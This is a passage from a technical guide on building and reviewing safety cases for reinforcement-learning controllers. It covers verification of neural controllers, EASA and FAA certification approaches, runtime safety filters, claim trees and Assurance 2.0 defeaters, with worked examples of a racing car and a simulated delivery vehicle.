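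The aim was to prove that the car, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre strip, would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, which was long enough to get round the bend. The tool Verisig split the strip into pieces a few millimetres wide and analysed each one separately. According to the published averages, each successful proof took roughly 40 to 115 hours of processor time. Only about 10% of that time was spent on the network, and most of the rest was spent on the plant, particularly on working out which wall each beam would hit.

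The car's LiDAR has 1,081 beams, but Verisig could handle only about 40. Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 controllers that used 21 beams, and Verisig proved the property for seven of them. With 41 beams, the proof was incomplete because two of its 100 pieces were still unfinished after 24 hours.

They then drove each of the 12 controllers ten times in a real hallway with the same dimensions, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then with them exposed. The table shows their combined results.

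| Controllers | Crashes with surfaces covered | Crashes with surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with a proof | 6 of 70 runs (9%) | 23 of 70 runs (33%) |
| Five without a proof | 5 of 50 runs (10%) | 21 of 50 runs (42%) |

The proof ruled out coming within 0.3 metres of a wall, but the verified cars hit a wall in 9% of runs even under the better conditions. With the surfaces exposed, one verified controller crashed in all ten runs and another in eight.

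The model relied on the assumption that each sensor beam would return the distance to the nearest wall. This assumption failed when a beam hit a reflective surface and bounced away, which gave the car a reading as if nothing was there. Some of these faults occurred even after Ivanov and colleagues covered the surfaces. When they removed five beams near the bend in simulation, they saw similar crashes, and they could not train a controller that coped with the missing beams.

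Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlated strongly with safe behaviour when the surfaces were covered. Their results only weakly support this, because controllers without a proof crashed about as often as verified ones. The difficulty of the proof may have predicted crashes better. With the surfaces exposed, the five verified controllers that needed less splitting crashed in 5 of 50 runs, while the two that needed more crashed in 18 of 20. However, a different learning algorithm produced those two, so the algorithm could also explain the difference.

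### Assumptions to carry into the safety argument

The timing assumed for the controller can also change the result. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved that a pendulum controller updating its command every 0.05 seconds met its specification. A fourth tool modeled the same network with continuous updates and found a violation. A team therefore has to measure the delays on the real machine and include them in the model.

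The written specification and the simulator may also describe different systems. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car in a single lane could avoid the cars ahead and behind on a trip of any length, even with varying reaction times and braking force. When they applied the proof to a driving policy, they found inconsistencies between the specification they had received and the simulator that came with it. They tried to fix these but still found numerous counterexamples.

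The verification software can also be wrong. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, which gives tool developers a strong reason to be careful. Even so, one 2025 entrant sometimes reports that a property holds based on sampling rather than a proof. Kaulen and colleagues quote its developer's description of these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". An assurance argument should not present such an answer as a proof.

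Each assumption becomes a claim that needs its own evidence:

| Assumption | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The plant's equations are accurate enough | The same commands run on the machine and the model, with the differences inside the error the proof allows |
| Sensors behave as modelled | Recordings from the places where the system will work, including reflective surfaces and failed sensors |
| Commands arrive on time | Measured delays on the deployed computer |
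| Disturbances stay within their stated limits or probabilities | Field measurements, and a monitor that detects larger disturbances |
| The system starts in the proved set and finishes within the proved time | A check before each run and a time limit, or a proof that covers unlimited time |
| The formula matches the safety requirement | Independent review, and a known bad run that the formula rejects |
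| The verified network is the one in service | Matching files, and a check that the deployed computer's rounding does not change the result |
| The verification tool is correct | A tool with sound arithmetic, and agreement with a second tool |

For the racing car, the claim could read: "From any start in the 20-centimetre strip, the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, provided it moves as modelled and every LiDAR beam returns the distance to the nearest wall." A few minutes of LiDAR recordings from the uncovered hallway would have shown that the last condition was false.

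## What other published procedures and regulators ask for

A developer with proofs, test results and a list of assumptions still needs to know how much evidence is enough. Besides AMLAS-RL and RL-STPA, researchers have published several procedures for building that evidence, and aviation regulators have started writing requirements for learned systems. Most of those requirements were still aimed at supervised learning in late 2026, so anyone seeking approval for a reinforcement-learning controller has to adapt them or agree on the evidence case by case.

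### Procedures from researchers

Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) wrote a safety case for a learned component on the Quanser QCar, a self-driving model car. They started from a finished component and applied three of the six AMLAS stages (scoping, requirements and deployment). They left out data, learning and verification, the stages where reinforcement learning differs most from supervised learning. Their case is therefore weak evidence that AMLAS suits a learned policy, even though it involved a physical vehicle.

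A company that buys a finished policy would be in a similar position. It could run its own missions and count the collisions, but it could not tell from the network's weights which reward function the developers used, which states the policy visited in training, or how many candidate policies they discarded. Without that last number, the buyer should put little trust in the seller's internal test scores. The buyer would be sensible to make the development log part of the purchase.

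SAFE-RL, a framework by Dearstyne and colleagues (2025), uses questions, grouped under three goals, instead of stages. Three experts tried it on their own systems. The questions can reveal unsupported assumptions early. One expert, for example, had assumed that some anomaly detection would already be on board. However, three sets of answers cannot show whether systems with good answers fail less often.

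Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) wrote their certification scheme because the guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in 2023 covered only supervised learning. The scheme grades aviation uses from A to D, and the grade determines what evidence certification requires. For the two most critical grades, the scheme would require a second certification if an aircraft project retrained its policy between flight tests, as InnoCube's team did.

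The Safety Critical Systems Club made a much smaller change in 2022, when it reworded its objective on unfamiliar inputs. This shows how easily a standard's wording can be changed to cover reinforcement learning, but deciding what counts as meeting the objective is harder. For the delivery vehicle, tests with one of its 48 range sensors switched off would be relevant, but the objective sets no limit on how often the vehicle may then crash.

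### How aviation grades a learned system

Aviation engineers give each function a development assurance level (DAL) based on how much harm a failure could cause. The levels run from A, for potentially catastrophic failures, through D, for failures with minor effects, to E, for failures with no effect. Levels closer to A require more rigorous development and checking.

EASA also grades systems by the role people play. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) describes four levels:

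| AI level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Have no direct contact with it |
| 1 | Supports people's analysis or decisions | Decide |
| 2 | Makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically | Oversee it |
| 3 | Carries out operations automatically | Intervene rarely or never in real time |

The simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest would be at Level 3, since nobody approves its manoeuvres. If the same network only suggested manoeuvres to a pilot, it would be at Level 1.

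### EASA's proposed rules and guidance

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. They set out general specifications for AI at Levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover supervised learning and unsupervised learning (which finds patterns in unlabelled data), and EASA will add reinforcement learning later. The proposal would not cover the forest drone, both because it learned by reinforcement and because it flies itself.

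The omission follows from EASA's decision, in its terms of reference *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, to base the rulemaking on Issue 02 of its concept paper, a guidance document from March 2024. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that EASA's concept papers up to that point acknowledged reinforcement learning but treated it as more complex and did not fully address it.

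EASA added reinforcement learning to its guidance in Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, published on 3 June 2026. The new issue also adds Level 3 systems and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules (EASA, 2026). The agency took comments until 12 August and plans a consolidation phase. Its consultation page lists no version later than this proposal. The programme for the agency's AI conference on 9 and 10 September included updates on the concept paper and industry talks on reinforcement learning.

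Rulemaking has been slow. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that comments on NPA 2025-07 had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, was still to come.

EASA's draft guidance covers reinforcement learning, but its proposed rules do not. EASA took 20 months to get from Issue 02 of its guidance to a proposed rule. At the same pace, a proposed rule covering reinforcement learning would appear around February 2028, although one previous case is a poor basis for a forecast.

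In the meantime, EASA can set requirements for individual projects through special conditions and certification review items. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, report that manufacturers have already used this route for early AI applications. They also quote EASA as initially excluding AI components at levels A and B, and add that it would accept only components trained offline by supervised learning. Unless EASA has relaxed this position, a reinforcement-learning controller would need an exception to be considered.

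### What Proposed Issue 03 could mean for a policy

Proposed Issue 03 is not binding. An unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), summarises its opening chapters, and some of the ideas there are directly relevant to learned controllers.

One requirement described in the post is that developers justify the "training data, scenarios or knowledge base". Because scenarios are included, developers of a reinforcement-learning policy could justify a training plan, as in AMLAS-RL, instead of a fixed data set.

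Another is delegated oversight, in which an independent system does the monitoring instead of a person. InnoCube's independent monitor is a simple example. A monitor for the forest drone would be harder to build because it would have to determine from the drone's speed, the wind and the distance to the nearest tree whether there was still time to turn.

The draft also allows shadow operations, in which a system gathers experience in real conditions. A detector can run silently on a working aircraft, and its developers can check its answers afterwards. A policy that proposes commands while another controller flies provides much weaker evidence, because the records have the same limits as any log of another controller. Developers could still use the records to compare real sensor noise, delays and the mix of weather with those in the simulator.

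Finally, EASA proposes allowing an AI system's required assurance level to drop by one if the system makes operations safer overall, except where a failure could be catastrophic. To claim this net safety benefit, a developer would need a fair comparison with the existing controller. For example, a developer could not base such a claim on the accuracy of Astrobee's learned policy.

### Adapting objectives written for supervised learning

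EASA's earlier concept papers contain more detailed objectives, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise. Most have a rough equivalent for a policy, and the last column gives a possible reading for reinforcement learning.

| Objective | What EASA expects | Possible equivalent for a policy |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07 and DM-08 | Complete, accurate and correctly labelled data | An accurate simulator, a reviewed reward function and counts of the states visited |
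| LM-02 and LM-05 | Good performance on independent data that reflect operations | Good performance on missions that the developers have not seen |
| LM-03 | A qualified training environment, if the developer claims credit for it | A qualified simulator as well as qualified training software |
| LM-04 | A numerical bound on how well the model generalises | A bound on mission failures for a stated mix of missions |
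| LM-06 | No loss of performance when moving the model to the aircraft's computer | Closed-loop tests of the converted policy |

EASA uses "training environment" to mean the computers and software libraries that carry out the training, not the simulator or machine in which a policy is trained. It prefers developers to rely on this environment as little as possible and to concentrate on the finished model. That works for a detector, because a team can test it on real images however it was trained. But a policy's test missions often come from the same simulator as its training, so a fault in the simulator can affect both the training and the tests.

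The conversion objective, LM-06, deserves more attention for a policy than for a detector, because a policy's small errors can accumulate. Suppose rounding on the aircraft's computer turns the aircraft an extra 0.1 degrees at each step. The difference looks negligible on any single step, but if the policy never corrects it, the heading is off by 25 degrees after 250 steps. A good policy would use its sensor readings to steer back. Comparing outputs alone would not show whether it does, so the team should also run complete missions on the converted version.

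EASA also says that an AI tool used during development may not need qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. It asks people who rely on unchecked output in safety-related work to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. By that standard, a language model could draft a controller's reward function without being qualified, as long as engineers verified the result themselves.

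### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects. It wants applicants to use existing safety processes wherever these work and to settle anything new in an issue paper, in which the agency and the applicant agree on how to show compliance for that project.

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after deployment, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. It intends to approve learned AI first. A frozen policy counts as learned AI, even if it was trained by reinforcement learning. The roadmap is therefore less restrictive for such a policy than a rule that accepts only supervised learning, but the applicant still has to find evidence that the FAA will accept.

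The best-documented example is an advisory tool from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins replaced a computationally intensive algorithm with a small neural network. Collins deliberately chose a low-risk function, at level D, with a pilot making every decision. It gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating domain, and its training data and process. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA approved in an issue paper.

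This is good evidence that a neural network can get through the existing process, though one of the three authors works for Collins. It is much weaker evidence about controllers, because a learned flight controller would lack two advantages that this network had. The old algorithm could presumably supply a correct answer for any flight condition, which made the network's errors easy to measure, and a bad recommendation does not move the aircraft unless the pilot accepts it.

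In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements for each system. They assume that the developer has data with expected outputs, so some need a new interpretation for the delivery vehicle:

| Characteristic | FAA's meaning | Possible evidence for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | None directly, because no single wheel command is correct |
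| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operating domain | Complete missions, including some with failed sensors |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in use | The collision rate, 5.4% in general verification |
| Confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | A 95% upper bound of 7.4% on collisions |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | Changes in wheel commands and in mission results |
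| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Practice in each kind of situation, counted after training |

Measuring sensitivity in both the policy's output and the system's behaviour is useful because the size of an output change doesn't determine whether it is harmful. A tiny change in one reading could change the output a lot by switching the policy between two safe routes round an obstacle, while a small output change in a narrow gap could cause a collision.

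### The joint aviation standard

EASA and the FAA usually accept the same technical standards, so that a manufacturer does not have to do the work twice. For machine learning, a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has been drafting a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee drew on AMLAS, among other sources.

According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from August, the first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning that finishes before deployment, and only up to level C. The committee planned to publish it in June 2026 and leave reinforcement learning to a second issue. It was still working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and warned that the schedule could change, so an applicant should check the current status before relying on any draft.

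A second issue would not necessarily allow a learned flight controller. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and a controller that can crash an aircraft may well fall into one of them. An applicant might argue that a safety filter makes the policy's mistakes less serious. EASA allows no reduction just because a learned component is part of a larger system, so the applicant would have to show that the filter works whatever the policy does. The overall case would be harder to make if the policy had come to depend on its filter, as some of the simulated docking policies did.

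The draft standard splits development into two parts. Engineers first define requirements, collect data, and train and verify a model. They then implement the model on the aircraft and verify it again there. The committee calls the process W-shaped because each part forms a V in diagrams that run from requirements down to design and back up to testing.

de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, work through an example in which a camera system finds an aircraft waiting to refuel in flight. They require each of four lighting conditions to supply 25% of the images. The equivalent rule for a policy would be ambiguous. Suppose a drone practises equally often in four kinds of weather, and its missions last 200 steps in strong wind but 100 in the other three. Strong wind then accounts for 25%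 of the missions but 40% of the steps. A training plan should specify which of the two it controls.

Conventional software standards offer little help with the network itself. Testers normally measure how much of a program their tests have run. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single input exercises every neuron to some degree, so one test can reach 100% coverage. One test could likewise reach 100% coverage of the delivery vehicle's policy, even if the vehicle didn't start near the obstacle in that test.

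The FAA's main concern is that the draft focuses on how developers build a model and doesn't cover the finished product enough. This objection is stronger for reinforcement learning. In Tanaka and Mahmood's pendulum experiment, documenting the training process well would not have shown which runs produced working policies. But an assessor needs some evidence about the process, such as the number of candidate policies, to judge a finished policy's test scores.

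### Road vehicles and military aircraft

Road vehicles have separate standards. UL 4600, first published in April 2020, covers the safety evaluation of autonomous products and asks for a safety case for the whole product. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers safety-related AI in production road vehicles. Neither is specific to reinforcement learning, so developers who use it still have to work out what evidence to provide about rewards, exploration and simulators. A safety case built with AMLAS-RL could supply part of that evidence, although the delivery vehicle in the published example is too simple to show how well this would work for a car.

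EASA's rules do not apply to military aircraft, which each European country regulates for itself. De Cacqueray and colleagues, who work for Airbus's defence business, note that military authorities often adapt civil standards but may need to add requirements for combat conditions. So if a civil standard does not cover reinforcement learning, military certification has the same gap unless the national authority fills it.

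### Questions an authority could ask now

In its September paper, EASA suggests questions that authorities can raise in early discussions with applicants, without waiting for final rules. The questions apply to any type of learning. The delivery vehicle's published evidence covers some of them much better than others.

One question is whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The 500 missions with random placement test normal conditions, and the 250 starts near the obstacle are a reasonable set of edge cases. None of the tests cover abnormal conditions, such as a failed sensor or a slipping wheel. An authority could ask for those tests before discussing any of the percentages.

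EASA also suggests asking what the system should not be used for. For the vehicle, the answer would include starting within 0.3 metres of the obstacle, and the operator would have to explain how it would prevent this.

Other questions are about how the operator will detect falling performance, changed conditions and unexpected behaviour after deployment, and who is responsible for a decision when nobody supervises it in real time. Imrie and colleagues do not say who would read the vehicle's log of erroneous behaviour or who could take the vehicle out of service, and a real applicant would need to name those people.

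## Putting the argument together and reviewing it

A developer still has to arrange the answers to an authority's questions into one argument. The top claim is that the system is safe enough for its stated use. The claims directly below it depend on whether the developer wants people to trust the policy, a safety filter around it, or the way a learning system changes.

### Relying on the policy

The most direct argument, used in AMLAS-RL, is that the policy itself meets its safety requirements. The strongest version of this argument has hidden tests with confidence bounds for every requirement, a justified training plan, and evidence from the finished machine. For the finished machine, Paterson and colleagues set out three claims: differences between the development and deployment platforms do no harm, integration tests show that the deployed component works well enough, and the operator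 will deal with any assumption that fails in service.

This structure suits tasks in which safety depends on how well the policy performs. No filter can guarantee that the delivery vehicle arrives before its energy runs out, so a claim about arrival needs evidence about the policy. The permitted failure rate also has to be high enough to verify by testing.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* why testing alone cannot support much stricter claims. After $n$ hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another $n$ failure-free hours is only about 50%. Airliners are allowed at most about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and showing this by testing would take around 115,000 years. Aircraft engineers need much less testing because they already have good reasons to believe that the software contains no critical faults.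 If they are 95% confident of this beforehand, $n$ failure-free hours make another $10n$ likely.

Bloomfield and Rushby base that prior confidence on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which developers rarely have for a neural network. An argument that relies on the policy therefore depends heavily on the policy's test results, and it can fail without warning if conditions in service differ from those in the tests.

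### Relying on a filter

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, urge engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". A filter makes this possible, because the argument can assume that the policy might output any command at all. It then needs four claims:

- The filter's rule excludes every state that leads to the hazard.
- The filter enforces the rule whatever the policy commands.
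- The sensors, plant model and backup controller are good enough for the filter to work.
- No command can reach the machine without going through the filter.

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, in which a verified controller takes over when an unverified one brings the system too close to danger. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers do not have to do the same job. The verified controller can abandon the mission as long as it prevents harm. Developers can retrain the policy without repeating the safety proof, though they still need to test the new policy's performance with the filter.

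*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) adds checks at run time so that not even the backup controller has to be verified in advance. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, although the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. This strongly supports treating a policy as untrusted, provided the real aircraft behave as the proof assumes.

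A filter suits a hazard that engineers can define precisely and escape with a known action. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) gives the example of an aircraft that uses a neural network to taxi. Separate monitors use inertial sensors, computer vision and GPS, and a contingency manager can order the aircraft to slow down or halt. Halting keeps the aircraft on the taxiway, but the designers also had to limit unnecessary stops on the runway.

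A filter protects only against the hazards its rule covers, so a collision filter would not limit the delivery vehicle's exposure to unsafe zones. Faulty perception can also defeat a filter. In *Models Are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby warn that many autonomous vehicles use machine learning to build a model of their surroundings, and that engineers cannot assure the model's accuracy. If the model omits an obstacle, the policy may steer the vehicle towards it and the filter will let the command through.

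### Relying on safe changes

A system that keeps learning also needs an argument about versions of the policy that do not exist yet. Bragg and Habli provide an outline, with these main nodes:

| Node | Content | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The reinforcement-learning system is acceptably safe | Support from G2 to G5 |
| C1 | What "acceptably safe" means to the people affected | A definition |
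| C3 | The environment, including users and other stakeholders | A description |
| S1 | Argue over how the system reconfigures itself | Nothing separate, since G2 to G5 carry it out |
| G2 | The system is in a safe configuration | Marked as undeveloped |
| G3 | It can reconfigure without introducing new hazardous behaviour | Evidence |
| G4 | If it can't, it can move safely to a fail-safe state | Evidence |
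| G5 | The fail-safe state is safe | Evidence |

Bragg and Habli leave the evidence for G3, G4 and G5 outside the scope of their paper, so all four claims still need support.

This structure suits a system that has a reliable fail-safe state and a good reason to keep learning. Bragg and Habli suggest that very tight limits on learning could stop a system from discovering the safest behaviour. The argument would be strongest if each new version had to pass fixed tests before taking control and the previous version remained available as a backup.

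Developers can also put a filter around a controller that is still learning. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) retrain a neural controller online while a backup controller protects the system. In the traditional design, the backup stays in control once it takes over, but theirs can return control to the neural controller. They tried it on a ground rover among obstacles and on an artificial pancreas.

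Frequent updates give substandard versions more chances to pass a test by luck, but a system can also become unsafe without changing. If a floor becomes slippery, a safe configuration may become dangerous with no update to trigger a check. G2 has to cover this case, so it needs evidence from service as well as from tests. Bragg and Habli recommend monitoring for warning signs that appear before an accident.

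The delivery vehicle has no reliable fail-safe state, so it could not use this structure as it stands. A better plan would be to choose a structure for each hazard, using a filter to address collisions and evidence about the policy to address exposure and arrival.

### A claim tree for the delivery vehicle

The published design has no filter, so its claim tree depends on the policy. In the version below, the numbering shows which claims support which. "Supported" means the evidence is good enough to accept the claim, "contradicted" means there is clear evidence against it, and "unsupported" covers everything in between.

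| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **1. The policy is safe enough for deliveries in its operating domain** | Unsupported | Claims 1.1 to 1.5 are not all supported |
| **1.1 The safety requirements are adequate** | Unsupported | See 1.1.1 and 1.1.2 |
| 1.1.1 One collision in ten missions is acceptable | Unsupported | No published reason |
| 1.1.2 The requirements cover faults such as a failed sensor | Contradicted | None of the three does |
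| **1.2 The policy meets its requirements in simulation** | Unsupported | See 1.2.1 to 1.2.6 |
| 1.2.1 It arrives with energy left on at least 60% of missions with random placement | Unsupported | 60.8%, but the lower bound is 57.1% |
| 1.2.2 It does so when starting near the obstacle | Unsupported | 57.6%, which could be bad luck |
| 1.2.3 It never spends more than 20 steps in unsafe zones with random placement | Unsupported | The results give only an average |
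| 1.2.4 It never does so when starting near the obstacle | Contradicted | The average is 23.48, so some missions exceeded 20 |
| 1.2.5 It hits the obstacle on at most 10% of missions with random placement | Supported | 5.4%, with an upper bound of 7.4% |
| 1.2.6 It does so when starting near the obstacle | Unsupported | 7.6%, but the upper bound is 11.0% |
| **1.3 Training was adequate** | Unsupported | See 1.3.1 and 1.3.2 |
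| 1.3.1 The reward reflects every requirement | Contradicted | It has no term for energy or arrival |
| 1.3.2 Training included enough practice near the obstacle | Unsupported | No published count |
| **1.4 The results apply to a real vehicle** | Unsupported | The vehicle exists only in a simulator |
| **1.5 The vehicle will stay safe in service** | Unsupported | The deployment stage is a sketch, with no proven fallback |

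Only the collision claim for random placement has enough support. Imrie and colleagues were therefore right not to pass the vehicle.

The claims at the top are unsupported rather than contradicted, because an argument can fail even if its conclusion is true. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) accepts a parent claim only if all the claims below it are true, so one false claim is enough to make the argument fail. The goods might still survive 25 steps of exposure, for example, but the operator has no adequate case for using the vehicle.

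The tree also shows how much each repair would achieve. Excluding close starts from the operating domain would remove claims 1.2.2, 1.2.4 and 1.2.6, as long as the vehicle never met the same conditions during a mission. It would not help with arrival from random starts. The easiest repair is probably to count the missions with more than 20 unsafe steps.

### Recording and answering doubts

Developers tend to look for evidence that their system is safe, so a good argument also needs a record of reasons why it might not be. Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases, records these as defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds, all of which apply to the delivery vehicle:

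- A rebutting defeater gives a reason why a claim may be false. For example, some missions starting near the obstacle exceeded the exposure limit.
- An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence. The reported collision rate of 7.56% can't come from 1,000 missions.
- An undercutting defeater identifies a gap in the reasoning. An average below 20 steps does not show that every mission stayed below 20.

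Suppose a reviewer doubts the claim that training discouraged collisions, because the published reward formula awards 10 points for a collision. In Assurance 2.0, as soon as the reviewer records the doubt, that claim and every claim that depends on it become unsupported. An investigator then runs the reward code on a collision to see what score it gives.

If the score goes up, the investigation has sustained the defeater, and the developers have to correct the code, retrain the policy and repeat the tests. If it goes down, the investigation has refuted the defeater and the claim recovers its earlier status. The record stays in the safety case either way, so later reviewers do not have to repeat the work.

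Some doubts will remain, and Bloomfield and Rushby allow developers to accept a defeater as a residual risk if its likelihood and worst consequences are small enough. They also warn that small risks add up. Ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable when a hundred are not. Uncertainty about the delivery vehicle's simulator would be too important to accept this way, because almost every result depends on the simulator.

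The number of resolved doubts is a poor measure of confidence in an assurance case. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means that developers have resolved nine of ten defeaters. The unresolved defeater could be a spelling mistake or a reason to reject the whole case.

A short description of a doubt is often not enough for someone reading it years later. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on 46 papers to propose 16 criteria for a useful record. These include who raised the doubt, why it matters, which version and conditions it applies to, what the developers did, what risk remains and what should prompt another review. One example challenges the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, because wind shear may occur higher up. For the forest drone, a card could also record that the team tested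 nothing between 4.5 and 9 metres per second. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems but have not yet tested whether the cards help reviewers find more problems.

Developers can raise defeaters while there is still time to change the design. *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry* describes a team that did this for an AI system monitoring a robotic arm used in human spaceflight. The team's argument covered both the system's error rates and the risk that operators would trust it too much.

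### When separate evidence shares an assumption

The close agreement between the delivery vehicle's internal tests, general verification and model check is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because all three use missions in Safety-Gymnasium (6,500 in total), where the policy was also trained. If the simulated wheels grip better than real ones, all three results could be wrong in the same direction, and the policy may have learned to exploit the extra grip.

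Suppose three checks each have a 5% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in 8,000. But if all three run in the same simulator, and there is a 10% chance that the simulator cannot reproduce the fault, the chance that all three miss it is just over 10%. More tests in that simulator would not reduce the chance below 10%.

Bloomfield and Rushby express the value of a second piece of evidence as

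$$\frac{P(C \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(C \mid E_1)} = \frac{P(E_2 \mid C, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1)}$$

where $C$ is the claim and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two pieces of evidence. The second piece helps most if it would be surprising unless the claim were true.

Suppose an assessor is 70% confident, after one set of simulated tests, that a real vehicle would meet its collision limit. Suppose also that a second set in the same simulator would pass 98% of the time if this claim is true and 95% of the time if it is false, because any simulator error would still be there. A pass would raise the assessor's confidence only to about 71%. If trials on a real vehicle would instead pass 90% of the time if the claim is true and 20% if it is false, a pass would raise confidence from 70% to about 91%.

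Filters can share assumptions with the policy too. Fog could affect both a camera-based policy and a computer-vision monitor, which is a good reason for Collins Aerospace to include inertial and GPS monitors. Proofs can have the same problem. The verified racing car crashed on a real track because the proof relied on a sensor model that ignored reflections.

Confidence scores can hide gaps in an argument. If an argument needs three claims and an assessor is 95% confident in each, the most cautious calculation adds the three 5% doubts and gives at least 85% confidence in the whole. Deleting one claim raises this minimum to 90%, so an argument that leaves out a hazard can score higher than one that includes it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore check that an argument is logically complete before they calculate any scores, and they use the scores mainly to compare arguments.

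### Questions for a reviewer, in order

A reviewer decides whether to accept the developers' case rather than rebuilding it, but may order independent tests. It makes sense to begin with questions whose answers could make later ones unnecessary.

1. **What exactly is the claim?** It should name the version of the policy, the operating domain and any filter, and state whether the policy keeps learning.
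2. **Who accepted the risk limits, and why?** If nobody can justify one collision in ten missions, a precise estimate of the collision rate won't help.
3. **Which hazards or faults have no requirement?** The reviewer should compare the hazard analysis with the requirements and look for gaps, such as failed sensors.
4. **What controls each hazard?** For a policy, ask for evidence of its behaviour. For a filter, ask what happens when its sensors or model are wrong. For a fail-safe state, ask whether the system can always reach it.
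5. **Does the evidence measure what the claim says?** Look for averages offered in support of a limit on every mission, and for proofs about a network offered as proofs about a vehicle.
6. **How strong is the evidence?** Ask for failure counts, confidence bounds and the number of policies the developers tried. Check that the tested file is the one in service.
7. **What single mistake could make several results wrong?** For the delivery vehicle, start with the simulator and ask for evidence that does not depend on it.
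8. **Which doubts remain open?** Each one needs an owner and either an answer or a reason for accepting the risk. A case with no recorded doubts probably needs a harder look.
9. **What would make the operator stop using the system?** Ask for specific triggers, such as a rise in filter interventions, and the name of someone with the authority to act. Ask which parts of the argument the team will repeat after retraining or a change of hardware.
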